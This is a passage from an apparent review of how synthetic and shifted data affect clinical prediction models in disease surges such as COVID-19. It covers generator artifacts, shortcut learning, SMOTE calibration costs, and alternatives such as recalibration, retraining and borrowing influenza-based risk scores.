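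Researchers working on lung scans have gone further by testing on real patients. In *COVID-rate*, Enshaei, Oikonomou and colleagues (2022) trained a network to outline COVID-19 damage on CT scans. They had 433 annotated images from 82 patients and made more by pasting the damaged areas into healthy scans. Some of their real test images came from a different scanner, which is a modest shift in the measurements.

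The final system achieved a Dice score of 0.81, where 1 would mean its outlines matched the radiologist's exactly. Enshaei and colleagues report that the inserted damage improved performance by adding variety. But the system also retrained itself on its most confident predictions for new scans, so the final score doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic images.

In *Diverse COVID-19 CT Image-to-Image Translation with Stacked Residual Dropout*, Lee and Chin (2022) used a GAN to make scans of people without COVID-19 appear to show the disease. They scored the images on realism and variety and had a radiologist examine them. Realism alone is not evidence that the images improve diagnosis, and a diagnostic model trained on them could still learn traces of the editing instead of signs of the disease.

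Both scan generators needed real images of lungs with COVID-19, so hospitals could not have used them to prepare before the first patients arrived. Once those patients had been scanned, the generators could have helped hospitals get more use from the scans.

### A network that practises on changing data

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* trains a network on millions of abstract synthetic prediction problems rather than on realistic synthetic patients. The rules in these problems change over time, so that the network can learn to predict under such changes.

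The original TabPFN receives a whole table at once: past cases with their outcomes, and new cases without them. It returns predictions for the new cases without adjusting any of its internal numbers. All its learning happens beforehand, on artificial tables. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, changed how those tables arise:

1. The program draws a random causal model with weighted links between its variables. Some of the variables become the inputs and another becomes the outcome.
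2. It selects a few causal relationships that will change over time.
3. It draws another random causal model, which takes the date as its input and gives the changes in strength for those relationships. Because one model controls all the changes, several relationships can change together.
4. It generates records for a series of periods, using the strengths that apply in each.
5. The network receives the earlier periods with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes in the later ones. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors.

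The researchers did this with about 30.7 million artificial datasets. The changes produce covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a mixture, depending on which variables happen to become inputs. Users can give the trained network a real table with a date for each record and get predictions in about 11 seconds on average.

Suppose the strength of the link between fever and sepsis is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in four successive years. A model that ignores the dates will learn something close to the average, 0.75. A network trained on many such trends can predict a value of about 0.5 for the fifth year. But if a new virus cuts the strength to 0.1 that year, the network can't predict the drop from the earlier data.

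Helli and colleagues tested the network on later periods of 18 datasets, without retraining it for each one. They compared it with ordinary TabPFN and with several models trained on each dataset separately.

| Test datasets | Accuracy, best alternative | Accuracy, Drift-Resilient TabPFN | AUROC, best alternative | AUROC, Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.688 | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.832 |
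| 8 artificial datasets | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| 10 real datasets | 0.712 | 0.736 | 0.820 | 0.822 |

Nearly all the gain in AUROC came from the artificial datasets. On real data the gain was 0.002, well within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that their artificial datasets had stronger shifts on average, and that real changes are more complicated and harder to extrapolate.

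Calibration on the real datasets improved more clearly, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies falling from 0.083 to 0.062. This may be the most useful result for a hospital, since overconfident predictions are dangerous in unfamiliar conditions. On test cases from the same periods as the training data, the network did slightly worse than ordinary TabPFN (AUROC 0.887 versus 0.894 on real datasets), though the difference could be due to chance.

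Only two of the 18 datasets are clinical. The others include chess games, house prices and car parking in Birmingham. One clinical dataset covers deaths among people over 50 in a Minnesota county, divided by the year of their blood sample. Its inputs include the number of days from enrolment to death or last follow-up, which nobody could know when making a real prediction. The other contains 303 heart patients divided by age, so it tests how well a model for younger patients works on older ones, which is a real shift but not one over time.

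The researchers don't describe any of the real datasets as having an abrupt shift. Three of them contain US census answers from 2015 to 2021, which may include effects of the pandemic, but the published results are averages over many datasets and don't show these three separately. In one artificial dataset, groups of points nearly collide, so the best dividing line between them changes suddenly. But the groups move steadily, and the network needed about four periods of data to learn where they were going, which a hospital in the first week of an outbreak doesn't have.

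### Mixing conditions within one table

A newer network was trained on data closer to what a hospital would have a few weeks into a surge, when its records mix ordinary patients with the new ones. *TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses artificial tables, but half of them combine records from two to four related "environments". All the environments in a table start from the same causal model. The table generator then alters some environments by changing the mix of inputs or outcomes, fixing a variable at one value, or replacing the rule that produces it. The network isn't given the environment each record came from.

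TAFFY had the best average rank on all 11 of the general benchmarks that Li and colleagues used. The mixed tables seem to have contributed, since adding them improved the average rank from 2.40 to 2.17 in a comparison with four other models. Spreading the same environments over separate tables worked less well. Because both versions used altered environments, this result is better evidence for the value of mixing than a comparison with unaltered environments would be. Ranks don't show how much accuracy improved, though.

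The training has two weaknesses as preparation for surges. First, the records with known outcomes and the records to predict always come from the same mixture, so the network is never trained to predict under conditions missing from its examples. Second, the changes in the mix are mild. The strongest would turn an even split between two outcomes into about 72 to 28. By the same measure of distance, the rise in positive COVID-19 tests at the hospital in Linz, from about 4.5 to 30 percent, was three and a half times as large. The benchmarks are general collections of tables and don't test performance in an outbreak.

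A hospital could still test the idea on records from 2020. It could give TAFFY the records of all its ordinary patients and the first few hundred surge patients, then check whether TAFFY makes better predictions for the following week than a model retrained in the usual way.

### Separating surge content from other gains

None of these studies combines a test on real surge patients with a check on what caused the improvement.

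| Study | Compared with | Real test data? | Shifted test data? | Likely source of any gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 health datasets | The same real records with nothing added | Yes | No | More records, and for LightGBM perhaps the generator's knowledge |
| HealthGen | Real records alone, or with untargeted synthetic patients | Yes | No | Better balance between groups |
| precisionFDA challenge | Models trained and tested on real veterans | Only for models trained on real data | No | No gain measured |
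| COVID-rate | Other versions of the system | Yes | Some scans from another scanner | Mixed with the system's other features |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Ordinary TabPFN and models trained on each dataset | 10 of 18 datasets | Yes, mostly gradual | Practice with changing rules |
| TAFFY | Other models, and versions without mixed tables | Yes | Not by design | Practice with mixed conditions |

Comparing a model trained only on real records with one also trained on synthetic surge patients would be a good start, but it couldn't identify the cause of any improvement. Two more training sets would help, each with as many added records as the surge set. One would add copies of real patients' records, and the other would add synthetic patients from ordinary conditions, with as many deaths as in the surge data.

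| Training data | AUROC on real surge patients |
|---|---|
| Real records | 0.80 |
| Real records and copies of them | 0.80 |
| Real records and synthetic ordinary patients, with extra deaths | 0.83 |
| Real records and synthetic surge patients | 0.83 |

In the full table, synthetic ordinary patients work just as well as the simulated surge, so the surge content added nothing. Researchers who had only the top and bottom rows would attribute the gain of 0.03 to the simulated surge. They would need to compare calibration in the same way, since the extra deaths can inflate the predicted risks.

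Such a study also needs enough outcomes. The 22 deaths in the Munich hospital's first wave would probably be too few to detect a gain of 0.03. The veterans' records are more promising, with 7,564 deaths in 2020 alone. They also contain a real shift. In an exploratory analysis for the precisionFDA challenge, the models did much worse when the researchers included data from 2021, after vaccines had arrived. A team could train on the 2020 records, add synthetic patients based on what researchers knew about vaccines and variants at the end of that year, and test every version on patients from 2021. This would test how well the models handle changes in disease and immunity, but it would reveal little about overcrowding unless the team also had records of staffing and bed use.

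## How synthetic data introduce artificial patterns, and how to detect them

Premise 4 is that neither generator artifacts nor worse performance on ordinary patients cancels the benefit of stress training. Artifacts are hard to rule out because a synthetic record can look normal to a doctor and still contain traces that a model uses for its predictions. A generator can also leave out important kinds of patients, combine measurements wrongly, produce too many deaths, or reproduce its designers' mistakes.

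### When the source of a record gives away the outcome

The best-known medical example uses only real images. Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, taking the positive and negative images from different collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network to find out what it had learned. Their first dataset had 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from journal articles and websites, and 112,120 X-rays without the disease from a single US hospital. Any difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis, including the style of the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

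DeGrave and colleagues trained another network on images from one region of Spain. In the 2020 preprint of their study, each network had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from its own dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset, a loss of about half its apparent skill above chance. When the researchers replaced the side marker on one negative image with the marker from a positive image, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50 percent.

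If all the surge patients in stress training come from a generator and most of them have the outcome, a model can learn to recognize synthetic patients instead of signs of the outcome. In *Synthetic Simplicity*, Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem with heart ultrasound images. They trained a network on 400 images showing two chambers of the heart and 400 showing four. When all the two-chamber images were real and all the four-chamber images were synthetic, the network learned to tell real images from synthetic ones and got almost every real four-chamber image wrong. When about half the images of each view were synthetic, accuracy was similar on real and synthetic images.

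Artificial patterns in synthetic data can be hard to see. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise only differences in image contrast. They applied it to 943 synthetic chest X-rays and 1,000 real ones, all meant to show no disease. Contrast alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95, although the synthetic images looked realistic and came from a generator trained on the same collection that supplied the real ones. In patient records, the equivalent might be the number of decimal places or the time between measurements.

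### A rounding pattern in laboratory values

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 9,000 real ordinary patients, 10 percent of whom deteriorate, and 1,000 synthetic surge patients, 60 percent of whom do. The generator represents the new disease correctly. A low count of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, is a danger sign in surge patients but is unrelated to risk in ordinary patients. However, the generator rounds all laboratory values to whole numbers, while the hospital's laboratory reports decimals.

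| Training patients | Number | Deteriorate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ordinary, low lymphocytes | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Real ordinary, normal lymphocytes | 8,100 | 810 | 10% |
| Synthetic surge, low lymphocytes | 700 | 560 | 80% |
| Synthetic surge, normal lymphocytes | 300 | 40 | 13% |

A flexible model can fit this table exactly. It predicts a 10 percent risk if the values have decimals. If they are whole numbers, it predicts an 80 percent risk for patients with low lymphocytes and 13 percent for the others. On new synthetic surge patients, its AUROC is 0.79 and its predicted risks are correct.

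When the real surge arrives, the disease is exactly the one the developers simulated. But the laboratory still reports decimals, so the model gives every patient a 10 percent risk. Its AUROC is 0.5, and it predicts 100 deteriorations among 1,000 patients when 600 occur, which is no better than a model trained only on the real records would have done.

Babu and colleagues avoided the shortcut by including real and synthetic images of both views, but this hospital has no real surge patients. Adding 9,000 synthetic ordinary patients would lower the average risk among rounded records from 60 to 15 percent, which might be enough for a simple model. A flexible model could still use the same rule, because every record with decimals would belong to an ordinary patient.

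A better solution is to pass the ordinary patients through the same generator and train only on its output. All 10,000 records then have whole numbers, so the model can't use rounding to tell patients apart and has to use the lymphocyte count. The hospital also needs to round new patients' values before entering them into the model.

| Results for 1,000 real surge patients | Risk, low lymphocytes | Risk, normal lymphocytes | AUROC | Total deteriorations |
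|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on decimals and whole numbers | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 100 predicted |
| Trained only on whole numbers | 41% | 10% | 0.79 | 315 predicted |
| True values | 80% | 13% | | 600 actual |

This is a large improvement, but the predicted risks are still too low for the surge and too high for ordinary patients with low lymphocytes, who get a risk of 41 percent instead of 10. The generator may blur useful details in the ordinary records or leave different traces in surge records. If developers know that rounding is the only artifact, they can round the real values and leave the rest of the ordinary records unchanged.

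DeGrave and Janizek recommend a similar precaution for real data in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Each hospital in a study should supply patients both with and without the disease. The results of Zhang and colleagues support this. They trained two models, and the one that scored higher on its own test images did worse on images from elsewhere. That model was trained on a public collection in which contrast and sharpness differed between patients with and without COVID-19. Its AUROC was 1.00 on its own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 elsewhere. The other model was trained on patients with and without the disease from the same hospitals, and its AUROC was 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

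### Missing kinds of patient

Generators tend to produce typical values and underrepresent extremes, according to Gu and colleagues. A model trained on their output may then have too few examples of patients with a rare but important warning sign.

Jang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Applicability of Synthetic Data*, trained models to predict death within seven years of colorectal cancer. They used 30,683 synthetic patients, generated from the records of three Korean institutions, and tested the models on real patients from another hospital.

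| | Synthetic patients | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Died within seven years | 6.3% | 19.9% |
| Cancer had grown into nerves | 0.7% | 29.4% |
| Cancer was an adenocarcinoma | 55.6% | 97.2% |

Growth into nerves is a well-established sign of a worse outlook, but only 209 of the synthetic patients had it. Models trained only on synthetic patients had a lower AUPR than models trained on the hospital's own patients in 10 of 12 comparisons, and three of these differences were statistically significant. They had a higher AUPR in the other two, but neither difference was significant. Part of the mismatch may come from real differences between the hospitals or from the removal of records with missing values, so we can't attribute all of it to the generator.

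Further training on the hospital's own patients gave better results, with a higher AUPR than the hospital-only models in 8 of 12 comparisons. But all four significant gains came from tests in which the researchers randomly discarded survivors to balance the training data. When they kept all the survivors, no difference was significant. The synthetic patients may therefore have mainly compensated for the discarded real ones.

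A generator can also produce too few difficult cases. Outside medicine, *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found that classifiers trained on real images recognised synthetic images more easily than comparable real ones. The researchers picked the synthetic images by hand, about 50 for each method, which could have favoured clear examples. If synthetic surge patients are all textbook cases, the model gets little training on the ambiguous patients for whom doctors most need help.

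### Combinations that don't occur in real patients

SMOTE can break fixed relationships between variables. For example, one real patient might be 1.50 metres tall and weigh 45 kilograms, and another might be 1.90 metres tall and weigh 108.3 kilograms. Their body mass indexes (weight divided by height squared) are 20 and 30. If SMOTE creates a patient halfway between them, that patient is 1.70 metres tall, weighs 76.65 kilograms and has a recorded index of 25, but the correct index for that height and weight is 26.5.

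This error would hardly matter to a doctor, but a flexible model could use it to recognise synthetic patients, as it could with the rounded laboratory values. Other errors could teach the model false clinical relationships. For example, if a generator assigned ventilators at random, a model could not learn that a normal oxygen level is less reassuring in a patient who needs a ventilator to maintain it.

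In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) warn that SMOTE can create unrealistic combinations of categories or laboratory values, but they did not measure how often this happens. No clinical experiment seems to have isolated how much such combinations harm a model's predictions.

### Too many positive cases

There is much more evidence about what happens when synthetic data make an outcome too common. Andersen and colleagues trained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, and on versions of those datasets in which half the patients had the outcome. They made these versions with SMOTE, by duplicating patients who had the outcome, or by discarding patients who didn't.

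None of the three methods improved the AUROC overall, and SMOTE lowered it by about 0.01. All three worsened the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if it happened and 0 if not). In a Norwegian dataset of 110,204 admissions for sepsis and similar conditions, 7.4 percent of patients died. SMOTE left the AUROC at 0.70 but raised the Brier score from 0.067 to 0.225. Giving every patient a 7.4 percent risk of death would have produced a Brier score of 0.069.

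In a study of 1,566 models on four health databases, Intharah and colleagues similarly found that duplicating or discarding patients generally led to overestimated risks without improving the AUROC.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a smaller increase in average calibration error with SMOTE, from 0.052 to 0.061 across five datasets. Recalibration on separate data then lowered it to 0.021. Most of the datasets were not clinical. In four of them, 24 to 35 percent of cases already had the outcome, so balancing changed its frequency much less than it would for a typical model that predicts hospital deaths.

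Recalibration has also worked in clinical models. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts serious aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the heart's arteries. After oversampling, the model predicted about 19 times as many aneurysms as occurred. Shifting all the predictions by the same amount corrected the total, although the highest predicted risks were still too high.

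Recalibration may only undo the damage done by SMOTE. For a model of delays in reaching hospital after a stroke, *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* reports a Brier score of 0.180 with SMOTE, 0.123 with SMOTE and recalibration, and 0.122 without SMOTE.

Applying the same correction to every patient's predicted odds is not enough if the synthetic patients differ from the real ones. Suppose a generator doubles the number of deaths in the training data. If the synthetic deaths are distributed like the real ones, every patient's odds of death double, and halving the predicted odds corrects them all. But if young patients make up twice as large a share of the synthetic deaths as of the real ones, young patients' odds triple, and halving them leaves them at 1.5 times the correct value.

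*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) measured this effect by applying the best possible single shift to models trained on oversampled data. On datasets where cases with and without the outcome overlapped, 86 percent of the models were still worse calibrated than a model trained without oversampling. Liu likewise found that the standard formula for correcting a changed outcome frequency didn't fix models trained with SMOTE, so they needed more flexible recalibration on real data.

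Before a surge happens, the only real patients available for recalibration are ordinary ones. Recalibrating on them can make the model safer on ordinary days but may also remove what it learned about the surge. In the lymphocyte example, recalibrating each predicted risk separately on ordinary patients would return everyone's predicted risk to 10 percent. The hospital would need to keep separate versions for ordinary and surge conditions, or give the model an input that distinguishes them.

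### Wrong assumptions in a simulator

A model can learn something false from simulated data even when the data contain no obvious artifact. Suppose the simulator's designers assume that a new virus will kill 1 percent of infected 30-year-olds, but the real figure is 5 percent. A model that learns perfectly from the simulation will predict 1 percent. Passing ordinary patients' data through the same simulator doesn't help with this kind of error.

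In the precisionFDA challenge, for example, far more synthetic patients needed a ventilator than had a recorded hospital stay. No study seems to have measured how much an assumption like this harms a bedside model on real patients. The closest evidence comes from forecasting. Béchade and colleagues tuned an adaptive ensemble on simulated outbreaks, and it performed best on them but not on real data.

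Developers can vary the assumptions they are unsure about, for example by simulating death rates from 0.5 to 10 percent. If the model's predictions change greatly with the assumed rate, those predictions depend on a guess. However, developers can't use this method to test assumptions they don't realise they have made.

### Whether surge data should look different

A common test for artifacts is to train a classifier to separate real records from synthetic ones. Jiang and colleagues explain that with equal numbers of each, accuracy near 50 percent means the classifier can't tell them apart, while much higher accuracy points to artifacts or a difference in distribution.

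Making synthetic records indistinguishable from real ones is a sensible goal when copying existing records, but not when generating surge data. If a classifier can't distinguish synthetic surge patients from ordinary ones, the model will probably learn little new from them. Osthus and colleagues' simulated outbreaks may have improved forecasts because COVID-19 resembled them more than it resembled older diseases.

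But in the rounding example, the difference between real and synthetic records made the training useless. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether it relied on lymphocyte counts or decimal places. Developers who expect surge data to look different could also dismiss a valid warning.

Developers can best address this by comparing real ordinary patients with synthetic ordinary patients from the same generator. These groups should look alike, so a classifier that separates them has found an artifact. Developers can then check whether the same artifact appears in the surge records. This comparison would reveal the rounding but miss an error that occurs only when the generator produces extreme values.

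A problem can exist in a small group of records even when accuracy is near 50 percent. If 2 percent of synthetic records contain an obvious error and the rest are indistinguishable from real ones, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of only 51 percent. Those records could still matter if, for example, they made up most of the synthetic deaths among young patients.

Doctors cannot reliably replace the classifier. The physicians in *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) identified 52 percent of real records and 54 percent of synthetic ones, about the same as guessing. But clinicians in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) recognised 86 percent of synthetic cases, helped by unnaturally polished conversations and invented medicines. Doctors can judge whether a patient is medically plausible, but they are unlikely to notice the small differences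 in contrast that Zhang and colleagues' network detected.

### What the other checks miss

The table applies other common checks to the model trained on both decimals and whole numbers.

| Check | Does it reveal the rounding problem? |
|---|---|
| Medical plausibility rules | No, whole numbers are plausible |
| Tail and dependence measures | Probably not, because rounding barely changes the values |
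| Training only on synthetic surge patients and testing on real ones | No, the AUROC is 0.79 |
| Testing on surge patients from a generator that keeps decimals | Yes, the AUROC falls to 0.50 |
| Rounding a real patient's values and repeating the prediction | Yes, with low lymphocytes the risk jumps from 10% to 80% |
| Testing on a held-out real surge | Yes, the AUROC is 0.50 |

A standard check is to train a model on synthetic data and test it on real data. *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records* does this for diagnoses including sepsis and respiratory failure, and compares the results with those of a model trained on real records. In the rounding example, this check would miss the problem, because a model trained only on synthetic patients never learns to treat decimals as a sign of low risk and so uses the lymphocyte count correctly. The failure appears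 only when the hospital mixes real and synthetic records, so developers need to test a model trained on the exact mixture they plan to use.

The proportions of that mixture also matter. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), adding 40,000 synthetic images to 500 real ones made a disease classifier worse. Adding them to about 20,000 real images neither helped nor hurt, and adding them to 40,000 real images raised the classifier's average score from 0.78 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

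Gu and colleagues recommend measuring whether extreme values are as common in synthetic data as in real data, and whether they occur together as often. These measures can detect lost variety and false combinations, but they need enough real extreme cases for comparison. The same limit applies to a new test that compares synthetic mammograms with real ones, described in Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026).

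An artifact may even raise a similarity score. *Synthetic Leprosy Image Generation Using Mask-Conditioned Latent Diffusion and Transfer Learning* (2026) trained a generator on skin photographs, many of which had blank blocks where someone had covered part of the image. The generator learned to draw the blocks. Some of the real test photographs also had them, so drawing them may have improved the generator's score. Similarity also doesn't guarantee that synthetic images are useful. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) found that selecting the most typical-looking synthetic scans did not ensure that they helped a tumour classifier.

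Synthetic patients should be compared with real patients that were not used to train the generator. A common check for SMOTE is whether each synthetic patient has the same outcome as the most similar real patient. That real patient is often one of the two that SMOTE combined to make the synthetic one, so the outcomes match automatically. On three clinical datasets, Hassanat and colleagues found that 30, 14 and 19 of 91 methods passed this check. None passed when they used real patients withheld from the generator.

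But real patients with the outcome also did badly on the stricter check, because most of the patients who resembled them did not have that outcome. The result is good evidence against the common check, but it doesn't prove that the synthetic patients were unrealistic.

Using several generators helps if they have different faults. If a second generator kept decimals, training on data from both would also fix the rounding problem, because some surge patients would have decimals. A second generator would not help if it left another trace that real patients lack, or if both generators shared a false assumption.

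Changing one suspected feature at a time gives clearer evidence about the cause, as when DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* added generator artifacts to real photographs before training. Artifacts of any strength made a classifier worse at recognising types of aircraft, but only strong ones affected recognition of broader categories. Real photographs with strong artifacts were still better training data than fully synthetic images, so errors in the synthetic images' content also mattered. However, researchers can only use this approach to test features they already suspect.

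Testing on a held-out real surge checks everything at once, including the assumptions about the disease. But it covers only one surge, and it can miss shortcuts that work in both the training and test data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex from X-rays, even at new hospitals. If COVID-19 was more common among men in both datasets, a network could score well partly by identifying men.

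Developers also have to save the real surge data for a final test. Suppose they instead use those data to compare 20 generators, none of which helps, and chance typically moves each model's AUROC up or down by 0.01. The best of the 20 will then appear to improve the AUROC by nearly 0.02.

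## Other ways to keep models reliable in a surge

A hospital has several alternatives to stress training, most of which use real patients' records. They differ in the data they need and how soon they can help.

| Method | Data it needs | When it can start to help |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow a related disease | Old records of, say, influenza patients | First day |
| Adjust to published rates | Death rates from places the disease reached earlier | When the first reports appear |
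| Train on many hospitals | Compatible records from other hospitals | First day |
| Add system load as an input | Old records with bed and staff figures | First day |
| Recalibrate | Outcomes of perhaps a hundred surge patients | Often after a month or more |
| Retrain | Outcomes of a thousand or more surge patients | After weeks or months |
| Abstain on uncertain patients | Recent patients with known outcomes | First day, but a shift can make it fail |
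| Pause the model | None | Immediately |

### Borrowing a related disease

At the start of 2020, health systems had millions of records of influenza patients but almost none of COVID-19 patients, so in *Seek COVER*, Williams, Markus and colleagues (2022) used influenza as a stand-in. They built three risk scores from data on about 2.1 million US patients who had seen a doctor with influenza or similar symptoms before 2020. The scores use only age, sex and a history of seven conditions. For example, a 63-year-old woman with diabetes and heart disease gets 65 points, which means a 6 percent risk of entering hospital with pneumonia within 30 days.

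Because training used no COVID-19 patients, the researchers could use all 44,507 in their databases for testing. These patients came from South Korea, Spain and the United States, and their records ended in April 2020.

| Outcome within 30 days | AUROC, influenza patients | AUROC, COVID-19 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay with pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Pneumonia with intensive treatment or death | 0.84 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
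| Death | 0.90 | 0.72 to 0.90 |

The ranking carried over fairly well, though some of these figures rest on very few patients. The 0.91 comes from a South Korean database with only 22 such outcomes. Age explains much of the success. Among influenza patients, age and sex alone predicted death slightly better than the full score, and old age was dangerous in COVID-19 too. The scores would have done much worse with a disease that mainly killed young adults.

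Fridgeirsson and Reps (2025), in *PandemicPrediction*, followed the scores through 4.2 million US COVID-19 patients from January 2020 to mid-2023. AUROC peaked in the winter of 2020–21 and had fallen by about 0.07 by early 2023, after the arrival of vaccines, new treatments and the Omicron variant. The simple score for hospital admission did better in every period than a version that could use all recorded conditions and drugs.

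Fridgeirsson and Reps describe the scores as well calibrated from the first day of the pandemic, but their results support this only for deaths. In the first quarter of 2020, 28 percent of patients entered hospital, and the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 26 percentage points, so the score missed nearly all of the risk. In a typical quarter, the gap was 2.5 points. For deaths, the typical gap was 0.3 points, though even predicting no deaths at all would have given a gap of only about 1.2 points.

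Hospitals can use published death rates to correct part of this error before they have outcome data of their own. Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) did this for Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organisation, in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*. They trained a model of severe respiratory infection and sepsis on data from Clalit's members, then adjusted its predictions to match reported COVID-19 death rates by age and sex. Clalit began using the model around mid-March 2020, just before Israel's first COVID-19 death.

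The researchers later tested the model on 4,179 COVID-19 patients, of whom 143 died. Its AUROC was 0.943, and at a 5 percent threshold it flagged 15 percent of patients, including 88 percent of those who died. The wide age range made deaths easier to predict, since the patients who died were 80 on average and the others 43. Predicting deaths among hospital patients would be harder because they are closer in age. Still, this approach is a strong alternative to synthetic surge data, because it was ready almost as early and needed only real records and a table of death rates.

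The label-shift correction described earlier can make a similar adjustment with a single number. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ARMD-Predict* on models that predict antibiotic resistance. When they resampled the test data so that 40 percent of results showed resistance, the correction cut the typical calibration error from 0.20 to 0.06. However, they based the correction on the true rate of resistance, and the published rates available early in an outbreak may be quite inaccurate.

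### Recalibrating and retraining on surge patients

Recalibration keeps a model's ranking of patients and corrects its probabilities. The usual version fits two numbers, a and b, to recent patients with known outcomes:

log-odds of new risk = a + b × log-odds of old risk

The simplest version fixes b at 1, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor.

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) compared this with full retraining at Northwell Health, a group of New York hospitals. They trained a model on COVID-19 patients from the first wave, 23 percent of whom died within 28 days. Of 25,677 later patients, 11 percent died. The program checked calibration on a moving window of 2,000 patients and updated the model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage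 points.

| Update | Average calibration gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.758 |
| Recalibrate with a only | 0.021 | 0.753 |
| Recalibrate with a and b | 0.016 | 0.755 |
| Retrain with the same inputs | 0.014 | 0.749 |
| Retrain and choose the inputs again | 0.019 | 0.758 |

Adjusting a single number removed more than four-fifths of the calibration error, and retraining added almost no further improvement. The original model had become harmful, because decisions based on it would have been worse than treating all patients alike over a wide range of alert thresholds.

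Other COVID-19 studies point to calibration as the main problem. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* reports calibration problems in every model it tested, and most of the models predicted too many deaths. In *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool*, an early model ranked 2,892 later patients by risk nearly as well as it ranked the original patients, but its precision fell as deaths and ventilation became rarer.

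These updates take time. Northwell admitted 9,235 of the study's patients in the first 52 days, so its twelve hospitals would have filled a window of 2,000 in about 11 days, then waited 28 days for the outcomes. A single hospital of average size would have needed more than four months just to fill the window. It could estimate *a* alone from far fewer patients, but not precisely. If 20 of its first 100 patients die, the true death rate could plausibly be from 12 to 28 percent.

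Using only the outcomes known so far is risky because they come from an unusual group of patients. An earlier version of the Northwell model included only patients discharged by a cutoff date, which over-represented short stays. Levy and colleagues found that ignoring the 28-day wait made the updates look better than they would have been in practice.

Updates can also make a model worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* compared three ways to update a model of COVID-19 deaths, and none was best in every period. One update gave a C-index of 0.76, while the original model's C-index was at least 0.91 in every period.

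An update that scores better on validation data may do so by chance. Sunaryono (2026, *BRIDGE*) found that between 12.5 and 25.6 percent of the updates that passed such a check were no better on fresh data. Among updates that gained half a percentage point or less, the share was 38 to 64 percent. Sunaryono's stricter check selects an update using one part of the data, tests it on another, and accepts it only if a cautious estimate of the gain is large enough. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7 percent or less. But the procedure used at least 1,000 records with known outcomes, which a hospital won't have in the first weeks of a surge, and it can't show that an update will work for next month's patients.

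Developers who retrain must also decide how much old data to keep. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, compared training on the latest four months of COVID-19 data with training on all the data available so far. The recent data worked better in a national dataset of 941,140 hospital patients. The full history worked better in a Pennsylvania dataset of 35,293 patients, probably because it supplied more examples. A single hospital's dataset is closer in size to the Pennsylvania one.

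Sunaryono notes that regulators ask for control over changes to a medical model in use. Hospitals and suppliers would therefore do well to agree before a surge on which updates they may make and who can approve them.

### Training on many hospitals

Records from other hospitals may include kinds of patients that one hospital has never treated. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues tested how much training on such records helps models predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. They used 334,812 intensive-care stays from four datasets in Europe and the United States. Models trained on one dataset lost up to 0.21 in AUROC when tested on another. Models trained on three datasets usually did about as well on the fourth as the best of the three single-dataset models, but they often overestimated the risks.

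This gain is useful because nobody knows beforehand which hospital's data will fit best. It suggests that pooling helps in a surge if at least one of the hospitals has already treated similar patients, which won't be the case if the disease is new everywhere.

Rockenschaub and colleagues also tested five training methods designed to help models work at new hospitals. None consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data. VREx, which penalizes differences in error between hospitals, raised AUROC for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 on the Swiss data but lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 on the other three datasets. GroupDRO, which focuses on the hospital where the model performs worst, was significantly better than ordinary training in only 2 of 12 comparisons. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also tried GroupDRO, and its median AUROC at one of their four medical centers was 0.711, compared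 with 0.720 for ordinary pooling.

Results have been similarly disappointing for data that change over time. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) lists the sepsis study that followed patients from 2008 to 2019 among several that found mixed or negative results for such methods. Drift-Resilient TabPFN also gained almost nothing in AUROC on real datasets.

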